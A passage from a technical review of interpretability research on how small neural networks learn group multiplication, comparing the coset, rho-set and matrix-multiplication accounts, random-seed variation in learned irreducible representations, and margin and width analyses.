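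Each combination of card and place has one such pair of neurons, and the 25 pairs together identify the permutation. In the earlier example, where s swaps the first two cards and t the second and third, the product ts turns A B C D E into B C A D E. The five inactive pairs are those for B in first place, C in second, A in third, D in fourth and E in fifth. The other 20 are active, and each lowers the logits of all answers that would put its card in its place, so the right answer is the only one whose logit is not lowered.

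This scheme also produces the correlation between logits and characters that Chughtai and colleagues took as a sign of matrix multiplication. Suppose that each active pair subtracts exactly 1. An answer c that puts k cards in the same places as ab then scores k − 5. Since k is also the number of objects that abc⁻¹ leaves in place, it is one more than the standard character χ(abc⁻¹), so the score is χ(abc⁻¹) − 4. Counting shared cosets therefore gives the same logits, up to a constant, as taking the trace of a matrix product. Stander and colleagues prove a more general link between coset counts and characters, and conclude that a correlation between logits and characters cannot be used to distinguish the two accounts.

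### Causal tests

Stander and colleagues also tested predictions of the coset account by changing their trained S5 networks. The table gives their averages over 128 networks, alongside those from Wu and colleagues, who repeated the tests on 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53.

| Change | Accuracy, S5 | Loss, S5 | Accuracy, modulo 53 | Loss, modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
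| Swap left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of u only | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse the signs of u and v | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

The S5 results matched the predictions. Reversing one sign stops the matching values from cancelling, while reversing both leaves the zeros in place. Using the absolute value as the activation function lowers the loss, because one neuron can then do what otherwise takes two. Noise that raises values does more harm than noise that lowers them, because it activates neurons that should be inactive. Stander and colleagues emphasize the absolute-value test because the drop in loss does not follow from the 2023 account.

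The interventions could have refuted the coset account and did not, but the modulo 53 networks weaken this evidence. Since 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero, so its networks cannot use cosets in the ordinary sense. Yet every intervention had an effect in the same direction as in the other networks. Wu and colleagues explain the absolute-value result by writing ReLU(z) as z/2 + |z|/2. In the circuit they propose, the z/2 terms cancel across neurons, so replacing the ReLU with an absolute value doubles the logits. Doubling the logits roughly squares a small loss, which would reduce 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to about 4 × 10⁻¹², and the observed loss was even lower.

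Defenders of the coset account can appeal to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, which extends the idea to "approximate cosets". If a neuron's value follows a cosine of frequency 11, then in addition modulo 66 a step of 6 turns the angle through exactly one full circle, so the neuron is constant on the cosets of the subgroup {0, 6, 12, …}. Modulo 67, the same step covers 66/67 of a circle, so numbers 6 apart get almost the same value although no subgroup links them. *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication* reports exact or approximate cosets in networks trained on dihedral groups as well. If approximate cosets count, addition modulo 53 is no longer a clean control. But a neuron's approximate coset is just the set of numbers for which its cosine is positive, so the coset account of modular addition becomes hard to tell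 apart from the frequency account.

### The objections to the 2023 evidence

Stander and colleagues reviewed each piece of evidence for matrix multiplication and found that the ablations and the character pattern in the logits fit either account. They confirmed that weights and activations concentrate on particular irreps but attributed this to the cosets. Apart from the sign irrep, they found no representation matrices stored in the embeddings.

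They also listed observations that the 2023 account does not predict. The main one is that neurons are constant on cosets. An arbitrary mixture of the 16 entries of the standard matrices takes many different values, and nothing in the matrix method would limit it to five. The output weights of neurons tied to the same coset also had an average correlation of 0.81, compared with −0.002 for neurons tied to different subgroups of the same type, such as H₁ and H₂. The network thus treats each coset as a unit, even when several cosets belong to one irrep.

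Their remaining argument is that subgroups and irreps do not match one to one, so the two accounts cannot be equivalent. The general point is sound, since S5 has 156 subgroups and only seven irreps, but their example is weaker. It concerns D10, the ten symmetries of a pentagon, whose neurons concentrated on one 5-dimensional irrep in some runs and on the other in the rest. In their view, these are the same circuit, and the 2023 account would wrongly count them as two. But D10 lies inside F20, and a function on D10's 12 cosets is also constant on the six larger cosets of F20 if it belongs entirely to F20's 5-dimensional irrep, but not if it belongs to the other one. So neurons concentrated on different irreps distinguish different sets of permutations.

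### ρ-sets

Wu and colleagues found the missing connection in ρ-sets, which are finite sets of vectors that the matrices of a representation ρ rearrange among themselves. For the standard irrep, the simplest example is the five corners of the four-dimensional tetrahedron. In networks trained on two smaller groups, S4 and A5, the vectors they extracted from the weights formed an ordinary tetrahedron for S4 and an icosahedron for A5.

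Each neuron involves two vectors p and q from the ρ-set and a third vector r, which is the same for all neurons in the circuit. In the notation used earlier for a neuron's three lists, and up to scale,

u(a) = pᵀρ(a)r,  v(b) = −rᵀρ(b)q,  w(c) = −pᵀρ(c)q.

Here pᵀρ(a)r means "apply the matrix ρ(a) to r and take the dot product with p". For the standard irrep, let x₁ to x₅ be the dot products of r with the five corners. Then u(a) is the x-value of the corner that a moves to p, and v(b) is minus the x-value of the corner that b moves q to. If p is the first corner, q is the fifth, and the x-values are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, this is exactly the card neuron in the table above. The formula for w(c) makes the neuron lower the logit of every answer that moves q to p.

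A full circuit needs a neuron for each pair (p, q), which makes 25 for the standard irrep. (Several neurons can share the work of one pair.) Adding up their outputs and relabelling the corners gives the score of an answer c, apart from a constant:

score(c) = −Σ ReLU( x_π(k) − x_k ), summed over k from 1 to 5, where π = a⁻¹cb⁻¹.

For the right answer (c = ab), π is the identity and every term is zero. Any other answer rearranges the x-values. If the x-values are all different, at least one place receives a larger value than it had, so the sum is positive and the answer scores lower than the right one. The network does this by subtracting one number from another and checking whether the difference is positive, without multiplying two matrices.

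In the 2023 results, characters explained only 39% to 85% of the variance of the logits in S5 networks, a shortfall that Chughtai and colleagues attributed to noise from imperfect multiplication. But the formula implies that even a perfect ρ-set circuit would fall short of 100%. With the x-values above, an answer one swap away from ab scores 2 to 8 points below ab, depending on which values are swapped, whereas the character gives all ten such answers the same score. The standard character explains 53% of the variance for these values and at most 57% for any choice of r.

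In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the character explained at least 79% of what was left after removing the sign pattern, which is more than a single r allows. Its embeddings also had rank 17, whereas a single r would need only five directions. The network probably used several vectors r. Wu and colleagues also saw this in their runs and do not fully understand it.

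### Turning an explanation into a proof

Competing explanations had fitted the same networks, so Wu and colleagues looked for a stricter test than plausibility. Their test converts an explanation into a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. A computer program does this in four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealized version of the trained network.
2. Find the idealized network's margin, the gap between the logit of the right answer and the highest logit of a wrong one.
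3. Calculate a limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the input pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must get all of them right.

Because the program checks the real weights, its guarantee holds even if the explanation is false. A false explanation can only make the idealized network a poor match for the real one, which drives the guarantee towards zero. The explanation must also make the check faster than running all 14,400 pairs, which would establish the accuracy without any explanation. In an ideal ρ-set circuit, the score depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, so the margin is the same for every pair and one run of the network is enough to find it. The whole check took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every pair.

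Wu and colleagues applied the test to their 100 S5 networks, which had 128 hidden neurons like the earlier ones but were trained with different optimizer settings. The ρ-set explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. For most of the others it guaranteed nothing, and the average guarantee over all 100 was 50.4%. On inspection, 55 of the networks fit the explanation, and their average guarantee was 91.7%. The rest did not fit, either because r varied from neuron to neuron or because some pairs (p, q) had no neuron. Networks with a varying r tended to have a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a worse solution.

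The coset explanation gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0% for every network. It specifies that u and v cancel when the product is in the shared coset, but it doesn't specify how large their sum is otherwise or exactly what the output weights should be, so the program had to assume the worst case for both. The 2023 explanation gave no useful guarantee either, because it doesn't specify what the ReLU neurons compute. These results don't show that the earlier explanations are false. Wu and colleagues accept that their translation of the coset account may have been too pessimistic, and all 100 networks had neurons that were both constant on cosets and confined to single irreps. But the results do show that these facts about single neurons fall well short of explaining the whole network.

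The ρ-set account failed more often on other groups. It did not fit 48% of the networks trained on S4 and 78% of those trained on A5, mostly because of missing pairs.

### Translating between subgroups and irreps

The functions that are constant on each left coset of a subgroup H form a space with one dimension per coset. Multiplying by a group element permutes the cosets, so this space is a representation, and it splits into irreps. The result is simple for only some subgroups of S5. The table follows Wu and colleagues' list of decompositions, and "first" and "second" refer to the rows of the character table given earlier.

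| Subgroup | Elements | Cosets | Irreps in the functions on its cosets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5, the even permutations | 60 | 2 | trivial, sign |
| S4, fixing one object | 24 | 5 | trivial, standard |
| F20 | 20 | 6 | trivial, second 5-dimensional |
| S3 × S2, keeping a pair of objects together | 12 | 10 | trivial, standard, first 5-dimensional |
| A4, the even permutations in S4 | 12 | 10 | trivial, sign, standard, standard-sign |
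| D10 | 10 | 12 | trivial, sign, both 5-dimensional |
| S3, fixing two objects | 6 | 20 | trivial, standard (twice), first 5-dimensional, 6d |

The dimensions in each row add up to the number of cosets. For A5, a function with one value on even permutations and another on odd ones is a constant plus a multiple of the sign. For S4, the function has one value on each of the five cosets. The average of these values is the trivial part, and their differences from the average are the standard part.

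F20 corresponds to the second 5-dimensional irrep. The trace of a permutation matrix is the number of items it leaves in place. A single swap moves all six cosets of F20, so its trace is 0, and subtracting 1 for the trivial irrep leaves −1. In the character table, the second 5-dimensional irrep is the only one of the two with that value on a single swap.

In the first three rows of the table, a neuron that is constant on cosets and averages zero must belong to a single irrep. The values in the card example (4, 2, 0, −2 and −4) sum to zero, so they belong purely to the standard irrep. This isn't guaranteed in the later rows. A neuron constant on the cosets of A4 could mix up to four irreps, but the trained neurons always had values that made all but one cancel. Stander and colleagues say they cannot explain this, but suggest it may come from a tendency of training to maximize the margin.

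A function can belong to a single irrep without being constant on the cosets of any subgroup larger than the identity alone. The standard character, for example, belongs to the standard irrep but reaches its maximum only at the identity. Wu and colleagues prove that a ρ-set requires exactly these two properties. A function has both if and only if it has the form pᵀρ(g)q, where some subgroup larger than the identity alone leaves q unchanged. The function is then constant on the cosets of that subgroup. Each earlier group of researchers had therefore described the neuron correctly but only in part.

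### What it means to have learned an irrep

"The network learned an irrep" can mean that its weights lie very nearly in the subspace spanned by the irrep's matrix entries, and that its answers depend on those weights. All three research groups observed this concentration of weights. The stronger claim, that the network looks up two full matrices and multiplies them, holds clearly only for the sign irrep. For that irrep, the claim agrees with the coset account, because multiplying two signs is the same operation as combining the two cosets of A5.

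For the larger irreps, it is safer to say that a network has "learned" an irrep only in the weaker sense. A circuit with a single r counts as having learned the standard irrep in this sense, even though it never uses the whole standard matrix. Embedding variance and logit similarity measure this weaker property, so researchers can use them to compare which irreps appear across seeds, whichever account of the mechanism is right.

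## Which representations different random seeds learn

Chughtai and colleagues trained their one-hidden-layer network on S5 with 50 random seeds and recorded which irreps each run learned. They counted an irrep as learned, and called it a "key representation", if its logit similarity in the trained network exceeded 0.005. Sign and standard were the most common. Standard-sign, 5d-a and 5d-b were less common, at roughly equal rates, and no run learned 6d. Networks most often had two key representations, typically sign and standard, but some had more. Chughtai and colleagues describe the choice among valid solutions as somewhat arbitrary, even with the same architecture and training data.

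Some solutions are more likely than others, even if the choice is "somewhat arbitrary". None of the 50 runs learned 6d, although 32 of the 62 combinations of irreps that could solve the task include it, so about half the runs would have learned it if every combination were equally likely. Even if each run had only a 6% chance of learning 6d, the chance that none of the 50 would learn it is below 5%. The rates for the other five irreps are harder to estimate, because the counts appear only as bars in a chart and the appendix tables omit these runs. Wu and colleagues use the same chart to rank the irreps in more detail, and link the ranking to the number of neurons each irrep needs.

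### Final sets on S5, S6 and A5

Chughtai and colleagues published complete lists of the irreps learned by their 56 networks on seven groups, with four seeds per group and architecture. Their table lists each network's irreps by dimension, not in the order it learned them. S6 has ten non-trivial irreps: sign, four of dimension 5, two of dimension 9, two of dimension 10 and one of dimension 16. A5 has four: 3d-a, 3d-b, the 4-dimensional standard irrep and 5d-a.

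| Group and seed | MLP | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| S5, 1 | sign, standard, standard-sign, 5d-a | sign, standard-sign |
| S5, 2 | sign, standard | sign, standard-sign |
| S5, 3 | sign, standard, 5d-b | sign, standard |
| S5, 4 | sign, standard | sign, standard |
| S6, 1 | standard, standard-sign, 5d-a, 5d-b | 5d-b |
| S6, 2 | sign, standard, 5d-b | sign, 5d-b |
| S6, 3 | sign, standard, standard-sign, 5d-a, 5d-b | sign, 5d-b |
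| S6, 4 | sign, standard, standard-sign, 5d-b | sign, 5d-b |
| A5, 1 | 3d-a, 3d-b, standard | 3d-a, 3d-b |
| A5, 2 | 3d-a, 3d-b, standard | 3d-a, 3d-b |
| A5, 3 | 3d-a, standard, 5d-a | 3d-a, 3d-b, 5d-a |
| A5, 4 | 3d-a, 3d-b, standard, 5d-a | standard |

The transformers give the strongest evidence that the choice of irreps is arbitrary. On S5, two of them learned sign and standard, and the other two learned sign and standard-sign. All four learned one irrep of dimension 1 and one of dimension 4, so they differ in which irreps they learned, not in how many. On A5, the first and fourth transformers have no irrep in common. These are also working solutions, since 23 of the 24 networks in the table reached a test loss below 0.0001.

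The variation is limited, however. All eight S5 networks learned the sign representation, and all four S5 MLPs learned the standard representation. No S6 network learned any of the five irreps of dimension 9 or more.

The solutions also differ in quality. The S5 MLP with four irreps had a test loss of 3.1 × 10⁻⁵, more than ten times that of either MLP with two. On S6, the loss of the MLPs rose from 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ with three irreps to 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ with five. The number of irreps may therefore vary partly because some runs came closer than others to the best available solution.

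### Cyclic and dihedral groups

The cyclic and dihedral groups have far more irreps that a network can learn. Apart from sign, each non-trivial irrep of these groups is two-dimensional and has a frequency k, so the set of irreps a network learns is mostly a list of frequencies. No two of the 32 networks learned the same set.

| Group | Non-trivial irreps | Number learned, MLPs | Number learned, transformers |
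|---|---|---|---|
| C113 | 56 | 13, 11, 15, 10 | 3, 4, 4, 3 |
| C118 | 59 | 12, 12, 11, 12 | 5, 4, 4, 3 |
| D59 | 30 | 12, 10, 11, 9 | 4, 3, 3, 5 |
| D61 | 31 | 12, 15, 11, 11 | 9, 4, 4, 3 |

The frequency sets learned by the four C113 MLPs look like independent random draws when compared with one another. The number of shared frequencies, summed over the six pairs of networks, is 14. Random sets of the same sizes drawn from the 56 frequencies would give about 16.

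Within a single MLP, one frequency is often double another. The first C118 network learned 31, 49, 1, 12, 22 and 45, and also their doubles, 56, 20, 2, 24, 44 and 28. (Twice 31 is 62, which is the same frequency as 118 − 62 = 56.) Across the 16 MLPs in the table, 101 of the 177 frequencies are the double of another frequency in the same network, compared with about a quarter expected by chance. In the transformers, 2 of the 59 frequencies are.

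The shape of the ReLU offers a likely explanation. When a wave passes through a ReLU, the output also contains a wave of twice the frequency:

ReLU(cos x) = 1/π + (1/2) cos x + (2/3π) cos 2x − …

Neurons tuned to frequency k can therefore also add a pattern of frequency 2k to the logits. On this reading, the first C118 network selected six frequencies, not twelve.

### Fewer irreps in transformers

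Chughtai and colleagues report that transformers consistently learn fewer irreps than MLPs, although the transformers have more parameters. On S5, S6 and A5, the MLPs in the first table average 3.3 irreps and the transformers 1.9. On the cyclic and dihedral groups, the MLPs average 11.1 frequencies and the transformers 3.7.

Much of that second gap comes from frequencies that are double another frequency in the same network. Without them, the MLPs average 4.8 frequencies and the transformers 3.6. Excluding all of them overcorrects, because some are doubles only by coincidence, but the result suggests that the architectures differ less in how many frequencies they select than the raw counts imply.

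The comparison cannot show which feature of the architecture matters, because the transformer has attention, a wider hidden layer and a single embedding for both inputs. Two of the transformer's larger sets of irreps also come from runs that had unusually high test losses. The D61 run that learned nine irreps had a loss of 0.065 and the A5 run that learned three had a loss of 0.195, while the other 26 transformers had losses below 0.0001.

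Changing only the MLP's width seems to have little effect on which irreps it learns. Chughtai and colleagues varied the width from 32 to 256 neurons on S5 and saw no noticeable effect, though they give no counts. However, some narrow networks dropped the sign irrep late in training, which made room for a higher-dimensional irrep that generalizes better.

### How much the published runs can show

Four seeds can show that the set of learned irreps varies, since that takes only two runs with different results, but they are too few to estimate how often a network learns each irrep. An irrep that appears in half of all runs would be missing from all four seeds one time in 16, and one that appears in a quarter of runs almost a third of the time.

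The threshold of 0.005 is also very low, since an irrep can qualify by explaining only 0.0025% of the logits' variance (0.005 squared). In the S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the standard irrep explained 59%. The lists do not distinguish irreps that explain little of the variance from those that explain much of it, and they do not report the individual similarities. A higher threshold might shorten the longer lists and so reduce the variation between seeds in the number of irreps listed.

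The split among the S5 transformers does not depend on the threshold in this way. Sign alone cannot identify the product, so a network whose only key representations are sign and standard-sign must use standard-sign to find it, and a network whose only key representations are sign and standard must use standard.

Some pairs of transformers also have suspiciously similar results. The third and fourth S5 transformers have test losses of 9.39 × 10⁻⁸ and 9.51 × 10⁻⁸, and characters explain 59.06% of the logits' variance in one and 59.07% in the other. The third and fourth S6 transformers match almost as closely, as do the first and second on A5. If the runs in each pair were not independent, each of these groups has only three separate transformer results, and the split on S5 is two to one rather than even.

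A more innocent explanation is that networks with the same irreps sometimes converge on almost the same best solution. The fourth S5 MLP supports this explanation. It has a different architecture but also learned sign and standard, and characters explain 59.25% of the variance in its logits. Networks with the same irreps don't always match this closely, though. The first and second S5 transformers both learned sign and standard-sign, but characters explain 62.9% of the logit variance in the first and 73.5% in the second.

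### Later runs with more seeds

Larger experiments have followed, but none provides the missing counts. Stander and colleagues sorted the neurons of their 128 S5 and 100 S6 networks by subgroup, not by irrep. Every network had at least two sign neurons and at least a few neurons tied to the subgroups that fix one object, which on S5 correspond to the standard irrep. The mixture otherwise varied, and many networks used several subgroups, often including many that had only one or two neurons each.

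In these results, as in the 50 seeds, sign and standard are the irreps that networks learn most reliably on S5. The results also suggest that nearly all networks with this architecture have at least some neurons for standard. Those neurons may not form a working circuit, because a complete standard circuit needs at least 25. A network with only a few must compute most of its answer another way.

Wu and colleagues report that each of their networks contains several circuits, but do not count how many networks learned each irrep. Their 100 S5 runs all used the same training set, whereas Stander and colleagues drew a new one for every run. A count from the S5 runs would therefore show how much the learned irreps vary when the training set stays fixed.

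*The Rank the Task Demands* (2026) reports much less variation in a different architecture, whose memory is a matrix. It measures the matrix's effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in use, for S3, S4, A5, S5 and A6. In every run, the effective rank was within 30% of the dimension of the group's smallest faithful representation, and each group's average was within about 10%. Runs with similar effective ranks may still learn different representations, however. The smallest faithful dimension for S5 is 4, which is the dimension of both standard and standard-sign, and A5 has two irreps of its smallest faithful dimension, 3.

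The question was still open in September 2026. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a collection of problems for mathematicians, asks for the probability that a network learns each irrep, as a function of network width and weight decay strength. It names the tables by Chughtai and colleagues as the data a theorem would have to explain. Jeong and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the task itself fixes an essentially unique subspace.

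### The variation that symmetry forces

A symmetry argument shows which part of the variation between seeds is unavoidable. The argument follows from the training setup, not from an experiment. It uses automorphisms, which are relabellings φ of a group's elements that preserve every product, so that φ(ab) = φ(a)φ(b).

1. Take any training run and relabel all the elements by φ, both in the inputs and in the answers. Since φ preserves products, the multiplication table is still correct.
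2. The initial weights for each element come from the same random distribution, and the training set is a random sample of the table. The relabelled starting point is therefore exactly as likely as the original.
3. The optimizer applies the same rule to every element's weights, so the relabelled run follows the same path under the new labels.
4. If the original network learns an irrep ρ, the relabelled one learns the irrep that assigns to g the matrix ρ(φ(g)). Over many runs, these two irreps must be equally common.

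He and colleagues study networks that square the input to each neuron. They prove that training is equally likely to select each non-trivial irrep if the group's symmetries can turn any of them into any other.

In C113, multiplying every number by any m from 1 to 112 is an automorphism that turns frequency k into frequency mk. Because 113 is prime, a suitable m turns any frequency into any other, so all 56 must be equally likely. If strong universality means that every network learns the same irreps, this rules it out, because a set learned in every run would have to stay the same under every automorphism, and only the full set of 56 frequencies does. The variation in frequencies across C113 runs is therefore not evidence that training is equally likely to produce different kinds of solutions.

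The argument applies to the other groups as follows:

| Group | Irreps that must be equally likely |
|---|---|
| C113 | all 56 frequencies |
| C118 | the 29 odd frequencies; separately, the 29 even ones |
| D59 | all 29 frequencies |
| D61 | all 30 frequencies |
| A5 | 3d-a and 3d-b |
| S6 | standard and one of 5d-a and 5d-b; standard-sign and the other |
| S5 | none |

In A5, the relevant automorphism rearranges the labels 1 to 5 by an odd permutation, which is not in A5. Seven of the eight A5 networks learned 3d-a and six learned 3d-b, which is consistent with the prediction.

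S6 is the only permutation group with an automorphism that does more than rename the objects. This automorphism exchanges single swaps with products of three separate swaps, and it pairs off the four 5-dimensional irreps. It also pairs the two 10-dimensional irreps, but no network learned either of them. The MLPs fit the prediction well if 5d-b is the partner of standard, since all four MLPs learned both.

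The S6 transformers fit the argument less well, because all four learned 5d-b and none learned any other 5-dimensional irrep. If 5d-b and its partner are equally likely, four independent runs would all learn the same one one time in eight. That is weak evidence against the argument, and weaker still if two of the runs were near-duplicates. A shared training set could also explain the result, because the irreps in a pair are equally likely only on average over random training sets, and a particular training set may favour one of them in every run.

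The 100 S6 networks that Stander and colleagues trained would give a better test, because each had its own training set. S6 has two kinds of subgroup with the same structure as S5. The ordinary kind fixes one of the six objects, and the exceptional kind fixes none. An outer automorphism of S6 exchanges the two kinds, so neurons tied to each should be equally common across the 100 runs.

Even in C113, symmetry does not explain every difference between seeds. An automorphism never changes the number of irreps a network has, so it cannot explain why one MLP learned 10 frequencies and another learned 15. Two transformers each learned three frequencies, {16, 30, 56} and {11, 12, 18}, but no multiplier m turns the first set into the second.

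In S5, every automorphism has the form g → hgh⁻¹ for some fixed permutation h, which amounts to renaming the five objects. This leaves every character unchanged, so it maps each irrep to itself. (Multiplying by the sign exchanges standard and standard-sign, but it is not a relabelling of the permutations.) Each of the six irreps can therefore have its own probability of being learned, and symmetry would not have prevented all the networks from learning the same set. This makes the S5 runs much stronger evidence against strong universality than the C113 runs.

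The variation on S5 must instead come from randomness in the training run. Each update uses the whole training set, so the order of the examples adds no randomness. If the training data are also identical across runs, as Chughtai and colleagues describe, the initial weights are the main remaining source of randomness.

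## Whether dimension measures the cost of a representation

The most common irreps in the 50 S5 runs were sign and standard, and no run learned the 6-dimensional irrep. This looks like a preference for low dimension, but dimension can explain the preference only if it measures how complex an irrep is for a network. Chughtai and colleagues began with that assumption. They measured an irrep's complexity by the number of independent directions its matrix entries span, which is d² for an irrep of dimension d. Since the two 4-dimensional irreps are the smallest faithful ones, they expected networks to learn one of these two arbitrarily and nothing larger.

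Both expectations failed. Networks often learned 5-dimensional irreps, and they learned standard more often than standard-sign, although the two have the same dimension. The second result is stranger because Chughtai and colleagues report that standard-sign performs better than standard at equal weight norm (the same overall size of weights). They still see a loose link between an irrep's dimension and how often networks learn it. But they also suggest that higher-dimensional irreps may perform better at a given weight norm, which would leave it unclear which irrep is simplest.

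### Margins from the character table

Suppose a network's logits are exactly the character pattern χ(abc⁻¹) of one irrep. The margin is then the difference between the right answer's logit, which is the irrep's dimension d, and the best wrong answer's logit, which is the highest value elsewhere in that irrep's row of the character table.

| Irrep | Right answer | Best wrong answers | How many | Margin |
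|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 1 | 59 | 0 |
| Standard | 4 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Standard-sign | 4 | 1 | 40 | 3 |
| 5-dimensional, first | 5 | 1 | 45 | 4 |
| 5-dimensional, second | 5 | 1 | 45 | 4 |
| 6d | 6 | 1 | 24 | 5 |

Standard has the smallest margin of the five faithful irreps because the ten answers that differ from the right one by a single swap score 2. In standard-sign, those ten answers score −2, and the highest-scoring wrong answers differ from the right one by a 3-cycle, with or without a separate swap. Based on these margins, a network should learn standard-sign over standard, and 6d over all the others.

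Networks rarely learn standard alone, however. They usually learn it with sign, and at equal weights the pair has a margin of 3, as the earlier example showed. More generally, if the logits are the standard pattern plus c times the sign pattern, with c positive, an answer one swap away from the right one scores 2 + 2c below it. An answer one 3-cycle away stays 3 below it whatever the value of c, because a 3-cycle is even. All the other wrong answers are at least 4 lower. The margin is therefore

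min(2 + 2c, 3),

which reaches 3, the margin of standard-sign alone, at c = 0.5. In the S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the ratio of the two logit similarities puts c at about 0.66.

Adding sign to standard-sign does not raise its margin. The answers one 3-cycle away still score 3 below the right one, and sign only reduces the number of closest wrong answers from 40 to 20. Standard and standard-sign have the same characters on all 60 even permutations, so once a strong sign circuit has ruled out the answers of the wrong parity, the two irreps score the remaining answers identically. Sign therefore removes the advantage of standard-sign but gives no reason to prefer standard.

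### What a margin costs in weights

A network can double its margin by doubling its logits, so a margin means little until it is compared with the weights that produced it. Each character row has an average squared value of 1 across the group, so the raw margins come from logit patterns of equal overall size. But weight decay acts on the weights, and some patterns require larger weights than others.

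The main theoretical result on this trade-off comes from Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. They ask which network has the largest margin for a fixed weight norm, if the hidden layer squares its inputs and the data are the entire multiplication table. To compute their norm, L₂,₃, they take the Euclidean length of each neuron's input and output weights together, cube it, add up the cubes for all neurons and take the cube root. Cubing suits this architecture because doubling all of a neuron's weights multiplies both its output and its cubed length by eight, so a few large neurons and many small ones can produce the same output with the same norm.

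The theorem has three further conditions:

1. All the group's irreps can be written with real matrices, as they can for S5.
2. The network has at least 2 Σ d³ neurons, summed over the non-trivial irreps. For S5 that is 1,190.
3. For every conjugacy class except the identity, the sum of d^1.5 · χ over the non-trivial irreps is negative.

S5 only just meets the third condition. For 5-cycles the sum is 1 − 8 − 8 + 14.70, or about −0.30. (The character table that Morwani and colleagues print exchanges the rows for standard and standard-sign, but this makes no difference to the theorem because both have dimension 4.)

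Under these conditions, the largest possible margin for a group with |G| elements is

2 / ( 3 √(3|G|) · Σ d^2.5 ),

and every network that reaches it has two properties. Each neuron uses a single non-trivial irrep, and each non-trivial irrep has at least one neuron. The optimum for S5 therefore uses all six, including 6d. When Morwani and colleagues trained networks of this kind on S5 with a penalty on the L₂,₃ norm, the margin approached the predicted maximum and the larger irreps received more neurons. The third condition holds for the permutation groups up to S5 but not for every group. Where it fails, the best network may use only some of the irreps, though each neuron still keeps to one.

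The formulas in the proof also give the best margin for a network that has only some of the irreps available. With a single irrep, it is proportional to the raw margin divided by d^1.5. For combinations, one has to find the division of weight that does best against the closest wrong answer. For S5, the calculation gives these results:

| Irreps available | Best margin, as a share of the margin with all six |
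|---|---|
| Sign | 0% |
| Standard | 55% |
| 6d | 75% |
| Sign and standard | 78% |
| Either 5-dimensional irrep | 79% |
| Standard-sign | 83% |
| Standard and the second 5-dimensional | 92% |
| Standard-sign and the second 5-dimensional | 97% |
| All six | 100% |

Dimension does not predict this ranking. Standard and standard-sign have the same dimension, but the best margin of standard-sign is 50% larger, and 6d also does better than standard. Sign is useless alone, but at the best mixture it raises the margin of standard by 41% while taking up only 1/17 of the cubed norm. The pair still remains about 6% behind standard-sign alone, because sign uses some of the weight. For networks that square their inputs, the calculation therefore supports the claim that standard-sign performs better at equal weight norm, and it makes the preference for standard harder to explain.

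### Why trained networks can stop at a few irreps

The networks of Chughtai and colleagues typically used two irreps, not six. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers a different kind of network and a different penalty. Their networks used ReLU neurons, had 128 of them instead of 1,190, and were trained with ordinary weight decay on 40% of the table.

The strength of the penalty also matters. Morwani and colleagues relate the margin to training through an earlier result that the best solutions to the penalized training problem approach the largest margin as the penalty shrinks towards zero. When the penalty is not close to zero, the network balances lower loss against smaller weights. Once two irreps have brought the loss down to a few millionths, a third can reduce it only slightly. The table suggests that a third may add little to the margin too, since a well-chosen pair already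 reaches 97% of the full margin. The earlier result also covers only the best solutions, and gradient descent may reach a different one, depending on the initial weights.

Chughtai and colleagues suggest that a further reason is their network's two consecutive linear layers, the embedding and the hidden layer's input weights. Penalizing the squares of the weights in both layers has roughly the same effect as penalizing the sum of the singular values of their product. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts along each of its independent directions, so this penalty favours a product with few directions. The full matrices of sign and standard span 17 directions, while those of all six irreps span 119. The L₂,₃ norm has no such bias, because the inputs in Morwani and colleagues' network reach each neuron through a single layer.

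### Counting neurons

The number of neurons an irrep needs is another possible measure of the resources it takes to learn. Marchetti and colleagues prove that a two-layer network can learn a d-dimensional irrep's part of the task exactly with (k + 1) · 2^k · d^(k+1) neurons, where k is the number of elements multiplied. For the usual two inputs and a quadratic activation, this is 12d³. The table compares this number with two smaller counts.

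| Irrep | Sufficient width, 12d³ | Direct matrix product, 2d³ | Vectors in smallest ρ-set | Neurons in complete ρ-set circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Standard | 768 | 128 | 5 | 25 |
| 5-dimensional, second | 1,500 | 250 | 6 | 36 |
| Standard-sign | 768 | 128 | 10 | 100 |
| 5-dimensional, first | 1,500 | 250 | 10 | 100 |
| 6d | 2,592 | 432 | 20 | 400 |

By the first count, a network would need 7,140 neurons to learn all six irreps together, and 3,048 to learn only sign, standard, standard-sign and a 5-dimensional irrep. But one of Chughtai and colleagues' S5 networks learned those four with 128 ReLU neurons.

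The formula gives a sufficient width, but a narrower network may also succeed. Part of the excess arises because the proof also covers activations that add a linear term to the square, for which extracting a product xy takes four neurons. With pure squares, two are enough, because (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy. Morwani and colleagues use this identity to compute an irrep's character pattern exactly with 2d³ neurons, two for each of the d³ products of entries in a matrix multiplication. Strassen's method would need fewer. It multiplies 4 by 4 matrices with 49 products, which would reduce the number of neurons from 128 to 98.

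Marchetti and colleagues also require the network to reproduce the target outputs exactly, whereas a classifier only has to give the right answer the highest logit. They observe that networks too narrow for an exact solution can still perform well. Their large test of the width formula, with 2,205 training runs, used only cyclic groups, whose irreps all have dimension 1 over the complex numbers. It therefore could not show whether the required width grows as the cube of d.

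### Why standard beats standard-sign

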